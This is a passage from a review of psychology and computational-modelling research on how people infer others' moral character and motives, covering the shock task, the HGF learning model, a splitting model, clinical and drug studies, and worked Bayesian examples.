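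### A repeat in a prison

Siegel, Estrada and colleagues gave the same task to 119 men in a high-security prison in Connecticut (*Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior*, 2019). Beliefs about the bad agent were again more volatile (p = 0.020), and the men reported more uncertainty about that agent. The study extends the result to very different people, but it was not an independent replication because two of the four researchers had worked on the original studies.

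One finding is difficult to explain with the threat account. Men who had seen or suffered more kinds of violence reported a smaller difference in uncertainty between the two agents. If uncertainty drives the speed of learning, the difference in ω should also have been smaller in these men, but it was almost uncorrelated with exposure to violence (the correlation was 0.008). Siegel, Estrada and colleagues conclude that predicting somebody's choices and forming an overall impression of them are separate parts of learning. If they are right, people's reported uncertainty is weaker support for ω than it seemed in the original studies, where the two usually changed together.

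### "All good", "all bad" and excuses

Story and colleagues, who include Siegel, explain the asymmetry without appealing to threat. They propose that people can represent someone's character in two ways. Usually they place the person on a continuous scale and adjust the estimate as they learn more. Sometimes they instead put the person in one of two extreme categories, "all good" or "all bad". These categories are rigid, so an observer can change their mind about which one a person belongs in but not about what its members are like. Psychotherapists call this black-and-white view of people "splitting", and Story and colleagues built their model to describe it.

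In the model, behaviour depends on the agent's intentions and on outside circumstances, and the observer infers both. The observer can therefore keep a person in a category despite evidence against it. They look for an excuse, such as stress, when an "all good" person behaves badly, and suspect an ulterior motive or outside pressure when an "all bad" person behaves well.

A simplified example shows how much an excuse can protect a good opinion of someone. Suppose a person thinks there is a 90% chance that a colleague is all good and a 10% chance that the colleague is an ordinary mixture of good and bad. The colleague then takes credit for someone else's work. An ordinary colleague would do this 30% of the time. An all-good colleague would do it 1% of the time in normal conditions but 90% of the time under severe pressure, which occurs 5% of the time.

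If the observer ignores the possibility of pressure, the first offence lowers the chance that the colleague is all good from 90% to 23%. If the observer allows for pressure, the chance falls only to 62%, and the observer thinks there is an 83% chance that the colleague, if all good, was under pressure. A second offence lowers the chance that the colleague is all good to 23%. The observer therefore still thinks the colleague is probably all good after one offence, but not after two. Story and colleagues found similar sudden reversals in their simulations.

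This mechanism can produce the asymmetry if most people apply the category "all good" more readily than "all bad". The good agent's choices then tend to trigger "all good", after which the observer feels certain and learns little. The bad agent is usually not bad enough to trigger "all bad", so the observer keeps learning on the continuous scale. Siegel and colleagues think threat makes beliefs about the bad agent less stable, whereas Story and colleagues think beliefs about the good agent become fixed.

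### How well the categories fit

Story and colleagues tested the model on data from a clinical study, *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues, 2020). Of its 145 participants, 102 did not have borderline personality disorder.

The model fit better than the HGF by an average of 12.6 points per person on the Bayesian information criterion, and this advantage seems to come from the categories. Removing both categories, so that observers had only the continuous scale, worsened the fit by 18.0 points, which would put the model about 5 points behind the HGF. Removing the continuous scale instead worsened the fit by 135 points. People apparently do not usually sort others into saints and villains, but some of their ratings are more extreme than a single continuous scale can easily explain.

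Among people without the disorder, the fitted weight on "all bad" averaged 0.30, meaning that 30% of the initial weight they gave to the two extremes went to "all bad" and 70% to "all good". An even split would mean no leaning either way. A separate parameter sets how much weight the two extremes receive in total, so the 70% is not the share of people they thought were wholly good.

A result like this could be consistent with the null finding of Study 8. Story and colleagues point out that people may think saints are rare, and so predict middling choices for "most people", yet still recognise a saint when they encounter one. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that the category is hard to detect by asking people what they expect.

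The comparison with the HGF rests on character ratings rather than the predictions that the HGF was meant to explain, and it has other limits. Story and colleagues treat a rating as a direct report of κ, so they take a rating of 40 out of 100 to mean that the observer puts κ near 0.4. But someone who knows exactly what an agent charges may still hesitate to call a stranger nasty. This politeness would raise ratings and could look like a leaning towards "good". The HGF also had no free parameter for an initial leaning, and adding one might have closed part of the gap.

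The data also did not test the role of excuses. Participants in the shock task learn nothing about the agent's circumstances, although they could suppose that the experimenter had told the bad agent to behave badly. Story and colleagues say they could not reliably estimate how inclined each person was to blame circumstances. The fits therefore support the extreme categories much better than they support the idea that excuses protect those categories.

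The spill-over to basketball is also hard for this model to explain, because the model has only one scale, from bad to good. It could explain the result if the "all good" category included being good at things. The halo effect in Study 5 suggests that it might, but Story and colleagues did not model this.

Another problem is that ratings of the good agent in Study 6 fell by about 22 points within six choices, even though an observer who had put the agent in the "all good" category should at first have excused bad choices. This drop is consistent with the model if six bad choices in a row were enough to make observers abandon the category. The model can also produce a stronger response to bad behaviour if people believe that circumstances may make someone act better than they are but never worse. Both explanations are after the fact, as is the one Siegel and colleagues gave.

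Separate evidence suggests that explanations for bad behaviour affect how people judge it. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias"*, had 122 people read stories that revealed a character's motives one at a time. In one, a fishing captain decides against new nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Some readers first learned that the nets were so expensive that he would have to lay off many of his crew, and later that he sold dolphin fins on the black market. Others learned these facts in the opposite order. Across the stories, readers changed their judgements more when the good motive came second than when the bad one did.

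This advantage for good news disappeared in a later experiment when the new information was unrelated to the original act. Kim and colleagues found that people changed their minds more when they saw the behaviour as externally caused. It may therefore be much easier to change a bad impression by explaining the bad act than by adding a good one. In the shock task, agents can improve a bad impression only by adding good acts.

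### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The two accounts make opposite predictions about a much worse agent. Suppose researchers repeated the task with the original two agents and two more, at κ = 0.05 and κ = 0.95, who charge about 5 cents and $19 per shock. If threat causes uncertainty, beliefs about the agent who charges 5 cents should be the most volatile. If people hold an "all bad" category, this agent is the most likely to trigger it, and people should become certain about the agent and stop learning.

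The agent could then start to refuse low offers. On the threat account, people should revise their opinion quickly, whereas Story and colleagues would expect them to suspect a trick and wait for stronger evidence. Story and colleagues also predict that the average person forgives minor offences quickly and major ones slowly. Researchers could not test this prediction with an agent as mild as the original bad one.

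But a very bad agent would also make a clearer impression, so greater certainty about that agent would not by itself prove that people use categories. A second experiment could keep the agent's choices identical and vary only the threat, for example by telling half the participants that the agent would later decide how many shocks they received. If threat matters, these participants' beliefs should be more volatile than the others', which the splitting model does not predict.

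A separate experiment is needed to test whether excuses protect a good reputation. Some participants would learn that an agent was under pressure during certain choices, and others would learn that nothing unusual was happening. If excuses do protect a good reputation, it should survive a few harmful choices in the first group and fall sooner in the second. In all these experiments, the researchers would need to analyse predictions as well as ratings, because a rating already near the end of the scale cannot move much further, whatever participants have learned.

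## How the observer's own expectations shape the inference

The splitting model attributes differences in learning to observers' prior expectations, such as a readiness to see some people as wholly good. More ordinary expectations can also lead two observers to draw different conclusions from the same choices, without either reasoning badly.

### One choice, two conclusions

Suppose a hopeful observer and a suspicious one both watch an agent accept £5 for 5 extra shocks. As in the earlier worked example, κ can take five values and β is 1.

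| κ | Hopeful, before | Hopeful, after | Suspicious, before | Suspicious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average κ | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The hopeful observer's estimate changes more because the choice surprised them more. They had given it a 28% chance, while the suspicious observer had given it 72%. The gap between their estimates halves, and seeing more choices would narrow it further, provided neither observer had ruled out the agent's true κ from the start.

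Observers can also disagree about how quickly people change, which the HGF represents with ω. Suppose two observers have watched a long run of choices and both now estimate κ at 0.70, but one has an ω of −4 and the other −2. A single harmful choice lowers the first observer's estimate to 0.66 and the second's to 0.58. The second observer's stronger reaction is justified only if people's values often shift. The disagreement can persist even after much evidence, because each surprising choice moves the two estimates apart again.

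### Starting from oneself

An observer's own values are an obvious source for a prior about someone else's. An observer who would want £2 to shock a stranger has at least one piece of evidence about how much money people would want for doing so.

Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, tested where such priors come from. They scanned 32 people playing a cheating game. In each round, participants saw a die roll and reported either the true number or a false one that always paid more. After 50 of these choices, they completed two blocks that mixed further choices with predictions of what members of a group had reported. One group cheated 88% of the time and the other 22%. Most participants thought the groups were real, but the researchers had simulated them from the behaviour of two pilot volunteers.

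The learning models assumed that participants inferred how much a group's members wanted money and how morally averse they were to cheating. The models represented participants' initial expectations about each quantity as a bell curve. One version centred these curves on the participant's own values for both groups. Another did so only for the first group, and carried over what the participant had learned about it to the next. A third mixed the participant's own values with what they had learned. The first version fitted best, with an exceedance probability of 0.986 after a correction for chance differences between models.

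This is weaker evidence for self-projection than it looks. The researchers had told participants that the two groups behaved differently, which gave them a good reason not to carry over what they had learned about the first group to the second. Every version of the model also used the participant's own values as the prior for the first group, so the comparison could not test whether those values made a better prior than, for example, a general view of human nature. Participants predicted accurately after about ten trials, so few of their predictions depended much on the prior. The analysis also included only 28 people.

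In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) included models in which people's initial guess about a partner's preferences isn't based on their own. They recruited 50 people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense, unstable relationships and an unstable sense of self, and 53 people without it. Participants made 36 choices about how to split points with a stranger, predicted 54 choices by a new partner, and then made another 36 choices with a third partner. The models gave each person one weight for their own points and another for coming out ahead of the partner. A negative second weight meant that the person preferred equal splits.

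Four models covered every combination of two possible effects. In the first, people start from their own values when they predict a partner. In the second, their own values later move toward the partner's. Among people without the disorder, the model with both effects was the most common, with an estimated frequency of 59% and an exceedance probability of 0.98. Among people with the disorder, the model with neither effect was the most common, but the evidence was weaker (54% and 0.86).

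Self-projection did not help anyone in this game, because the researchers had chosen partners whose choices would match the participant's about half the time. A person who kept predicting their own choice would have done no better than guessing, though participants could not have known this at the start. This choice of partners may explain why the two groups had similar accuracy, at 77% without the disorder and 73% with it, which was not a significant difference.

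People with the disorder preferred equal splits about as much as the other group did. Their average weight on coming out ahead was −6.6, compared with −7.5 in the other group. But they initially expected their partner's weight to be close to zero, meaning that they expected a stranger to care much less about fairness than they did. Barnby and colleagues call this a neutral prior, though they acknowledge that an extremely uncertain prior centred on oneself could also describe this group.

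A different task seems at first to give the opposite result. In *A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Story, Ereira and colleagues, 2024), 38 people with the disorder and 74 without it watched customers in a shop buy umbrellas or sunshades. A shop manager saw only some of the purchases and was misled about others. On some trials participants predicted the next purchase, and on others they predicted what the manager would expect. People with the disorder let purchases that the manager had not seen influence their estimate of the manager's belief. This leakage averaged 0.14 for them and about zero for the others, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

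The manager task measures whether people attribute their own knowledge to someone else, while Barnby and colleagues measured whether people attribute their own values to someone else. A person could do one without the other, for instance by assuming that everybody shares their knowledge but that nobody is as fair as they are. The two studies also used different patients, so they don't show that the same people do both.

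### Learning about people and trusting them

In the prison study described earlier, Siegel and colleagues asked whether exposure to violence changes what people learn about others or how they use what they learn. The men reported which of 13 kinds of violence they had seen or suffered, and the median was nine.

The men correctly predicted 72% of the good agent's choices and 77% of the bad agent's, and their exposure to violence was unrelated to how well they learned about either agent. Men with more exposure also did not expect the agents to be nastier before seeing any choices, or report less trust in people generally. But they rated the good agent as less nice and the bad agent as less nasty, so the two seemed more alike to them.

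The men then played a trust game like the one in the original studies, with 100 points to entrust to each agent. Those with more exposure to violence entrusted less to the good agent (a correlation of −0.22) and earned fewer points overall (−0.33). Exposure was not significantly related to how much they entrusted to the bad agent. The men with more exposure could tell what each agent would do for money, but they used that knowledge less when deciding whom to trust.

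The reason may lie in what the men compared the agents with. To someone who has seen a stabbing, an agent who charges 43 cents for a safe electric shock and one who charges $2.40 may both seem fairly ordinary. This would explain why both ratings moved towards the middle. It would be a matter of wording if it affected only the ratings, but it extended to the trust game, where the men lost points by it. (They played for a place on a leader board, because the prison authorities did not allow payment.)

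Siegel and colleagues also propose that exposure to violence blurs men's impressions of others, which leads to misplaced caution and then to breaches of prison rules. Men who treated the two agents more alike tended to have more violations on record (a correlation of −0.21 between the difference in trust and violations). The results held when the analysis controlled for psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder and childhood trauma. But the researchers measured everything at about the same point in the men's lives and could not assign anyone to a violent upbringing, so the causal order is an assumption.

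### Pessimistic expectations and rigid beliefs

*A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* reports a case in which prior expectations did differ. It compared 20 untreated patients and 106 people without the disorder on the shock task. It also tested 23 patients who had completed treatment in a democratic therapeutic community, a form of group therapy that teaches cooperation. (The splitting model described earlier was fitted to 145 of these 149 people.)

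Before they saw any choices, untreated patients expected the agents to be nastier than the comparison group did (p = 0.013). They then revised their beliefs about the bad agent more slowly, and their beliefs about the good agent faster, than the comparison group did. They also felt more certain about the bad agent. This could help explain clinicians' reports that patients find it hard to forgive yet quickly turn against someone they admired.

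The researchers suggest that pessimism may be responsible, since a good agent surprises a person who expects the worst. This is only part of an explanation, because surprise in the HGF increases the prediction error, whereas the difference was in the learning rate, which depends on uncertainty. The treated patients were just as pessimistic beforehand but revised their beliefs about the bad agent much faster than the untreated patients did, so expectations alone do not explain why the untreated patients were slower.

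The model's assumptions probably don't explain the result. In the original studies, the HGF set every participant's starting belief at κ = 0.5. If it did the same here, a patient who expected a harmful agent and predicted harmful choices from the first trial would have appeared to learn quickly about the bad agent, which is the opposite of the result.

The study does not establish that the therapy made the difference, because patients were not randomly assigned to it and people who found it unhelpful had left the programme before the study could recruit them. The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the regressions used values from every trial, and 50 values from one patient provide much less information than one value from each of 50 patients. Patients did the task in an Oxford laboratory while the comparison group did it online, which may have contributed to the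 differences between those two groups.

The Oxford findings agree fairly well with those of Barnby and colleagues, whose patients also expected less of strangers than other people did and changed their beliefs less as they learned. The findings differ on good agents, about whom the Oxford patients changed their minds faster. Barnby and colleagues did not sort partners into good and bad, so their data can't resolve this difference.

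### Changing the observer with a drug

Clinical groups differ from other people in many ways at once. A drug trial can isolate one cause because researchers decide at random who takes the drug.

In *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs* (2023), Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues gave men either a placebo or 800 mg of sulpiride, an antipsychotic that blocks one family of dopamine receptors. The 76 men in the analysis played 25 rounds of a trust game with each of two trustees. They could invest up to 10 points per round, which the researchers tripled. The good trustee kept everything in 7 of the 25 rounds and the bad one in 18. In the remaining rounds, the trustees evened out the winnings. The men believed that the trustees had chosen their responses weeks earlier, so they had no reason to invest to influence them.

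Men on sulpiride changed their investments more from round to round. In a version of the HGF that also estimated each man's initial belief, the drug raised ω by 0.65 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.09 to 1.28). It had no clear effect on initial beliefs. On average, the men started out thinking a trustee had about a 67% chance of sharing. The drug seems to have changed how readily they revised their opinions rather than their initial expectations.

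ω was also higher for the bad trustee, as in the shock task. But Mikus and colleagues point out that the men had expected good behaviour, so there was more to learn about the trustee who betrayed them. That explanation is less available for the shock task, where observers on average expected an agent about midway between good and bad.

The effect of sulpiride on ω came almost entirely from men who carried a gene variant linked to higher dopamine availability. The effect was 1.25 standard deviations in carriers and 0.06 in the others. Mikus and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction. But each combination of drug and gene variant included only 17 to 21 men, and estimates from such small groups are often too large.

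In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) studied citalopram, the antidepressant that led people in Crockett's experiment to give up more money to spare a stranger pain. They assigned 74 healthy volunteers to a week of citalopram or placebo. Before and after that week, participants met four people who repeatedly chose either to split 10 pence evenly with them or to keep it all. Participants predicted each choice, then rated how much the person had been motivated by self-interest and how much by a wish to harm them.

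The researchers expected citalopram to make people see less harmful intent, but they found no evidence of this (p = 0.11), or of a change in how often participants expected a fair split (p = 0.48). This is some evidence against a simple version of self-projection, in which people judge others by themselves. If citalopram makes people more reluctant to hurt others, it should then also make them expect better of others. But this argument combines two different studies. The study of harm used a single dose and electric shocks, while the study of expectations used a week of treatment and small imaginary sums, and nobody measured both effects in the same people.

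The best model in Moutoussis and colleagues' study assumes that people begin by sorting each of another person's motives into two levels, one good for the observer and one bad, and then refine what those levels mean for that particular person. It fitted 64 of 73 participants clearly better than a model with six fixed levels. Citalopram, which acts on serotonin, seemed to make participants less sure what good and bad types of people do, and so quicker to refine their views (p = 0.023). But the researchers tested about ten parameters and had not predicted this result, and they say it needs replication.

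### What a shifted parameter means

The trial shows that sulpiride changed how the men invested. A higher ω summarises that change, but several processes could produce it, so the result does not prove that dopamine controls how uncertain people are about each other.

Forgetting is one of them. Sulpiride impaired working memory in these men, and those who made more errors on a memory test also had a higher ω. When Mikus and colleagues took memory into account, the overall effect of the drug shrank to 0.56 standard deviations, and the credible interval just included zero (−0.05 to 1.21). In carriers of the gene variant, the effect also shrank, to 0.69, but was still credible.

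Sulpiride also made the men less decisive in turning beliefs into investments. This effect was about one standard deviation, larger than the effect on ω. A drug that changes two or three parameters together may be acting on a single process that the model does not represent. The researchers found no clear effect on how the men rewarded or punished others in one-off games, so the drug had probably not just made them more sensitive to being treated well or badly.

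Researchers often test a model by simulating people with known parameters, fitting the model to the simulated choices and checking whether they get the same values back. Mikus and colleagues' model did well on this test. In Benistant and colleagues' study, the fitting recovered one parameter, for the noise in other people's choices, poorly and two others only moderately well. Poor recovery is a reason to distrust a parameter. But because the simulated people follow the model by construction, good recovery shows only that the data could separate volatile beliefs from erratic choices if real people also followed the model.

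Researchers need evidence beyond the model fit to identify a mechanism. For example, they could show players a list of all previous rounds. If sulpiride still raised ω, forgetting could not be the reason. Such evidence also matters when ω does not differ. In the prison study, ω was the same regardless of the men's exposure to violence, and an analysis of ω alone would have missed the difference in whom they trusted.

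### When watching changes the watcher

All these models let the observer's beliefs about the agent change but hold the observer's own values fixed. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* reports that those values change too. In its main experiment, 68 people in Oxford made 48 choices between money for themselves and real shocks for a stranger in a neighbouring room. Each then predicted 50 choices by an agent with a κ of either 0.8 or 0.2, and afterwards made the same 48 choices again in a new order.

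| Agent observed | Participant's κ before | Participant's κ after | Price per shock before | Price per shock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (κ = 0.8) | 0.44 | 0.52 | £0.79 | £1.08 |
| Bad (κ = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.41 | £1.00 | £0.69 |

(These prices correspond to the average κ.) Participants moved towards whichever agent they had watched, by similar amounts in both directions. Their choices did not become more or less consistent. An analysis of choices and decision times suggested that they gave more weight to whatever the agent seemed to care about, which was money for the bad agent and pain for the good one, and had not just acquired a general leaning towards one answer. Participants' reports of having been influenced matched the measured change better when the influence was good than when it was bad.

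One of the exclusions could have created part of this effect. The researchers dropped ten people whose own κ was already more extreme than that of the agent they were to watch. Because any measurement of κ contains some error, removing the lowest scorers from the group with the bad agent leaves people whose first scores were, on average, slightly too high. Their second scores would tend to fall whichever agent they had watched. In the other group, scores would tend to rise for the same reason. However, the result held when the researchers excluded both extremes from both groups, which removes most of this bias.

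Benistant and colleagues found a more one-sided effect. Their participants cheated on 55% of trials at first, 70% while learning about the dishonest group and 60% while learning about the honest one. Only the increase with the dishonest group was significant. Participants also predicted the dishonest group more accurately, but this did not explain the difference in cheating.

The studies also disagree about what changes. In the model that best fitted the cheating game, participants' own values (their desire for money and moral aversion to cheating) stay fixed, and cheating becomes more attractive in proportion to how likely they think others would be to do it. Yet when questioned at the end, 10 of 31 participants said they had thought cheating immoral at the start of the task and no longer did. The same model fitted best whether or not people reported a change of mind, so either the reports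 or the model may be incomplete. Timing could also matter, because participants in the cheating game made their choices between predictions, with the group fresh in mind, while those in the shock experiment chose after they had finished watching.

Barnby and colleagues found evidence of a change that lasts at least a little longer. People without borderline personality disorder shifted towards the preferences of the partner they had been predicting. They were now dividing points with somebody else, so they had no reason to please or repay that partner. In the best-fitting model, they shift further when they are unsure of their own preferences and sure of the partner's. People with the disorder shifted less, even when the researchers fitted their choices with a model that allowed a shift.

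If people use their own values as a prior, and watching someone shifts those values, it also shifts what they expect of the next person they meet. Someone who had watched the good agent in Oxford would start with an estimate of about 0.52 for a new stranger, and someone who had watched the bad agent with about 0.41, although neither had seen the stranger do anything. No study here has tested this directly. Benistant and colleagues took each participant's prior from choices the participant made before seeing either group, so their candidate priors did not include one that had shifted since then.

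Correlations between observers' own values and the values they attribute to agents are a common kind of evidence, but they are hard to interpret. If harsh observers tend to judge agents as harsh, for example, they may have projected their own values onto the agents or picked up the agents' values while watching. A single measurement of the observer's κ, taken afterwards, can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to measure κ before the first choice appears and again after the last.

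## Same behaviour, different motives, beliefs or circumstances

Siegel and colleagues' model attributes an agent's price for shocks to how much the agent cares about the receiver's pain. The price also depends on the agent's beliefs, other motives and need for the money. Observers who overlook these can be wrong about κ however many choices they see.

### An agent who doubts the shocks

Suppose an agent suspects that the experimenters are bluffing. If the agent thinks the shocks are real with probability p, each one counts for only that fraction of its usual weight, and the value of the more harmful option becomes

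V = (1 − κ)Δm − pκΔs

Setting V to zero gives the indifference price:

Δm/Δs = pκ/(1 − κ)

An agent with κ = 0.9 who is sure the shocks are real wants 0.9/0.1, or £9, per shock. If the same agent thinks there is only a 1-in-21 chance that they are real, the price falls to £9/21, which is £3/7, or about £0.43. The experimenters' bad agent, with κ = 0.3 and no doubts, charges 0.3/0.7, which is also £3/7. Many other pairs of value and belief lead to the same price:

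| κ | What the agent must believe to charge £0.43 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The shocks are real and hurt 3.9 times as much as the observer thinks |
| 0.3 | The shocks are certainly real |
| 0.5 | There is a 43% chance that they are real |
| 0.7 | There is an 18% chance |
| 0.9 | There is a 5% chance |

If both agents choose without error, they respond to every offer in the same way. An observer who initially thinks the callous believer is nine times as likely as the caring doubter will still think so after fifty choices.

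Noise in their choices can help an observer tell the believer from the doubter, but only if the observer knows β. The doubter's V is always one-seventh of the believer's, so with β = 1 for both, the believer takes £5 for 3 shocks 93% of the time and the doubter only 59%. But a doubter with β = 7 would choose exactly as a believer with β = 1 does.

Changing what the agents believe would be more informative. If both watched the receiver get a shock and were convinced it was real, the doubter's price would rise to £9 and the believer's would stay at £0.43. Asking them whether they believed in the shocks is easier, but anyone who has taken the money has a reason to say they never thought the shocks were real.

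Beliefs about the receiver matter too. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review when a wrongdoer's intentions, beliefs and desires affect moral judgement, and note that the other person's consent, capacity for suffering and perceived deservingness also count. An agent who remembers that the receiver volunteered for the experiment might accept a small payment to hurt them, yet refuse to hurt anyone who had not agreed to it.

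### Several motives for one act

A man gives up his Saturday to help a new colleague prepare a talk. He may be acting out of kindness or for other reasons, and each motive predicts different behaviour if the situation changes.

| Motive | When he would probably stop helping |
|---|---|
| Kindness | The newcomer no longer needs help |
| Fear of blame | Nobody would hold him responsible for a bad talk |
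| Reputation | Nobody will find out that he helped |
| Spite towards a third colleague, whom the newcomer might outshine | The third colleague leaves |
| Rivalry with the office's most helpful person | That person stops helping people |

An observer cannot distinguish these motives by watching him on one Saturday, or on ten Saturdays under the same conditions. The observer needs to see what he does when one of the conditions changes. He may also have several of these motives at once.

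A helper's motive matters to anyone who might come to rely on him. A newcomer at work, for example, would want to know whether the help will continue once the boss stops noticing. *The relational logic of moral inference* (Crockett, Everett and colleagues, 2021) reviews how people form and update impressions of moral character. According to the review, observers attend both to whether a decision was moral and to features of the decision that reveal how suitable the person would be as a partner in a relationship.

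### A model with four motives

Stanley and colleagues built a Bayesian model of an observer who tracks several motives together. If the chooser receives x points and the other person y, a simplified version of the utility function is

U = s·x + a·y − e·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0)

The weights stand for self-interest (s), altruism (a), envy (e) and guilt (g). Envy counts only when the chooser has less than the other person, and guilt only when the chooser has more. A negative value of a means that the chooser prefers the other person to have less, which is one form of spite. The observer assigns a probability to each combination of weights and updates it after every choice, as in the earlier example with five values of κ.

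Suppose someone could keep 4 points and leave the other person 1, but chooses 3 points each. An altruist with s = 1 and a = 0.6 would do this, because the equal split is worth 4.8 to them and the unequal one 4.6. So would someone with no altruism but a guilt weight of 0.4, who values the two splits at 3 and 2.8. We can tell them apart by offering a second choice, between 3 points each and a split that gives them 2 and the other person 5. The altruist takes the unequal split. The guilt-averse person refuses it, because they feel no guilt when the points are equal and would only lose a point by switching.

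An observer who only ever sees the chooser ahead cannot make this distinction. As long as x is greater than y, the function simplifies to

U = (s − g)x + (a + g)y

A chooser with s = 1, a = 0.1 and g = 0.3 then behaves exactly like one with s = 0.7, a = 0.4 and no guilt. The shock task has a similar problem. The receiver gets only pain and the agent is always better off, so a high κ could come from concern for the receiver or from discomfort at doing better than them.

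In the first experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four computer-controlled characters. The utilitarian weighted both players' points equally, the selfish character cared only about its own, the competitive one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and the masochist wanted less for itself. The table shows some changes in points that each would accept.

| Change for self, change for other | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
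|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| +2, +4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| +2, −4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| −2, +4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Accepting the first offer rules out only the masochist. Accepting the second as well rules out the competitive character, and only the response to the third separates the other two. The label "competitive" is ambiguous, because weights of +1 on one's own points and −1 on the other player's could equally describe spite or a wish to win.

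Each student made 160 predictions without being told whether they were right. The continuous model had an error score of 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of the models that sort people into types. In terms of probability, the continuous model typically assigned about 65% to the predictions students actually made, and the best model with types about 53%. A model that always assigned 50% would have scored about 9,200, better than several of the named rivals, including one that divides people into good and evil. The continuous model clearly fit the predictions best, but outperforming thousands of alternatives is less impressive when even the best of them barely improved on chance.

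In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting in groups of four to eight. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions. The best-performing one included the four motives above and three exponents, which let large amounts matter proportionally more or less than small ones.

| Motive | Average weight in people's own choices | Average weight predictors first expected |
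|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

People expected others to mind getting less than the other person and hardly mind getting more, but the choosers showed the opposite pattern. An observer with these expectations who saw somebody pick the equal split would probably put the choice down to altruism when guilt was the better explanation. The weights people attributed to others barely correlated with their own (0.03 for altruism), which counts against the idea that observers start from their own values.

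Stanley and colleagues report that, excluding people with antisocial or self-denying preferences, choosers valued their own points about nine times as much as the other player's. This figure is an average of individual ratios from only 30 people, so a few with almost no altruism can raise it a great deal. On average, these 30 people put 75.5% of their combined weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one.

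A third of choosers had a negative altruism weight, and Stanley and colleagues conclude that malice towards strangers is fairly common. A sceptic might say, with some reason, that it would be hasty to conclude this from the game. The students played for course credit, had eight seconds to decide and knew they might meet the same player again. Some may have been punishing a player who had treated them badly. The function has no terms for retaliation, reputation or fear of blame, so the effects of these motives would show up in its existing weights.

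Even when the function is correct, the motives are hard to measure in one person. In Stanley and colleagues' recovery test, with 60 choices per simulated person, the correlation between true and recovered weights was 0.86 for altruism but only 0.60 for guilt. Among the 73 real participants, a second function, which measures gains and losses from a midpoint of 3 points, described 37 better than the function that fit best overall. The best account of motives for about half the group therefore depends on whether the researcher uses one function for everyone.

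### Character or situation

Circumstances can lower an agent's price as much as doubt can. An agent with κ = 0.6 would normally want £1.50 per shock. If the rent is due and each pound is worth 3.5 times as much to them as usual, the price falls to £0.43. The observer could repeat the offers after payday, or check how much the agent wants for shocks to themselves, since someone desperate for money should accept less for those too.

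Some philosophers doubt that people have stable characters. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, sets out the situationist case made by John Doris and Gilbert Harman. In 1928 Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation correlated only about 0.20 with their honesty in another. Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience and Darley and Latané's study of bystanders seemed to show that moral behaviour depends much more on the situation than on personality. On this view, the general traits that observers infer from people's choices hardly exist.

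The usual reply is that single acts are a poor test of character. In a study that *Moral Character* describes, college students reported their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Reports from two moments on the same day correlated at 0.35 to 0.74, while students' averages for the two halves of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. Self-reports could exaggerate this consistency, because people who think of themselves as honest may keep saying so. Another study avoided this problem by having coders rate recorded snippets of speech for empathy, blame and similar behaviour, and still found correlations above 0.47. Neither study shows how participants would behave under unusual pressure, since daily routines tend to repeat the same situations.

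Averaging can reconcile much of the evidence. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.20, a standard statistical formula gives the following:

| Situations averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new situations | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

An observer can therefore learn a lot about how someone generally behaves and still predict their next act poorly. The last column can never exceed 0.45, however many situations the observer has seen. The situationists are right that single acts are hard to predict, but long-run tendencies can be learned, as their critics argue.

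The table counts different situations, and fifty choices about shocks in one laboratory are closer to one situation than to fifty. They make the estimate of κ less noisy but provide little evidence of how the agent treats a friend or a rival. Ten choices in each of five settings would be better evidence of character than fifty in one. Varied settings also help to test the kind of excuse that protects a good reputation in the splitting model, because an excuse such as pressure at work should not apply at home.

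### Evidence the observer never collects

Observers in the shock task see every choice the agent makes, but outside the laboratory, people decide whom to watch and whom to avoid depending on what they already think of them.

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* argues that bad first impressions are more stable than good ones because people keep seeing those they like and stop seeing those they dislike. Further contact tends to correct a mistaken good impression, but a mistaken bad impression ends the contact that could have corrected it.

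The flatmate example from the beginning quantifies this. A considerate flatmate washes up on 80% of evenings and an inconsiderate one on 20%, and the tenant starts at even odds. Suppose the tenant moves out as soon as the chance that the flatmate is considerate drops below 50%. The tenant eventually leaves every inconsiderate flatmate, but also leaves one in four considerate ones, usually because they didn't wash up on the first evening. In each case, the tenant leaves believing there is only a 20% chance that the flatmate is considerate. All the lasting mistakes are therefore about considerate flatmates.

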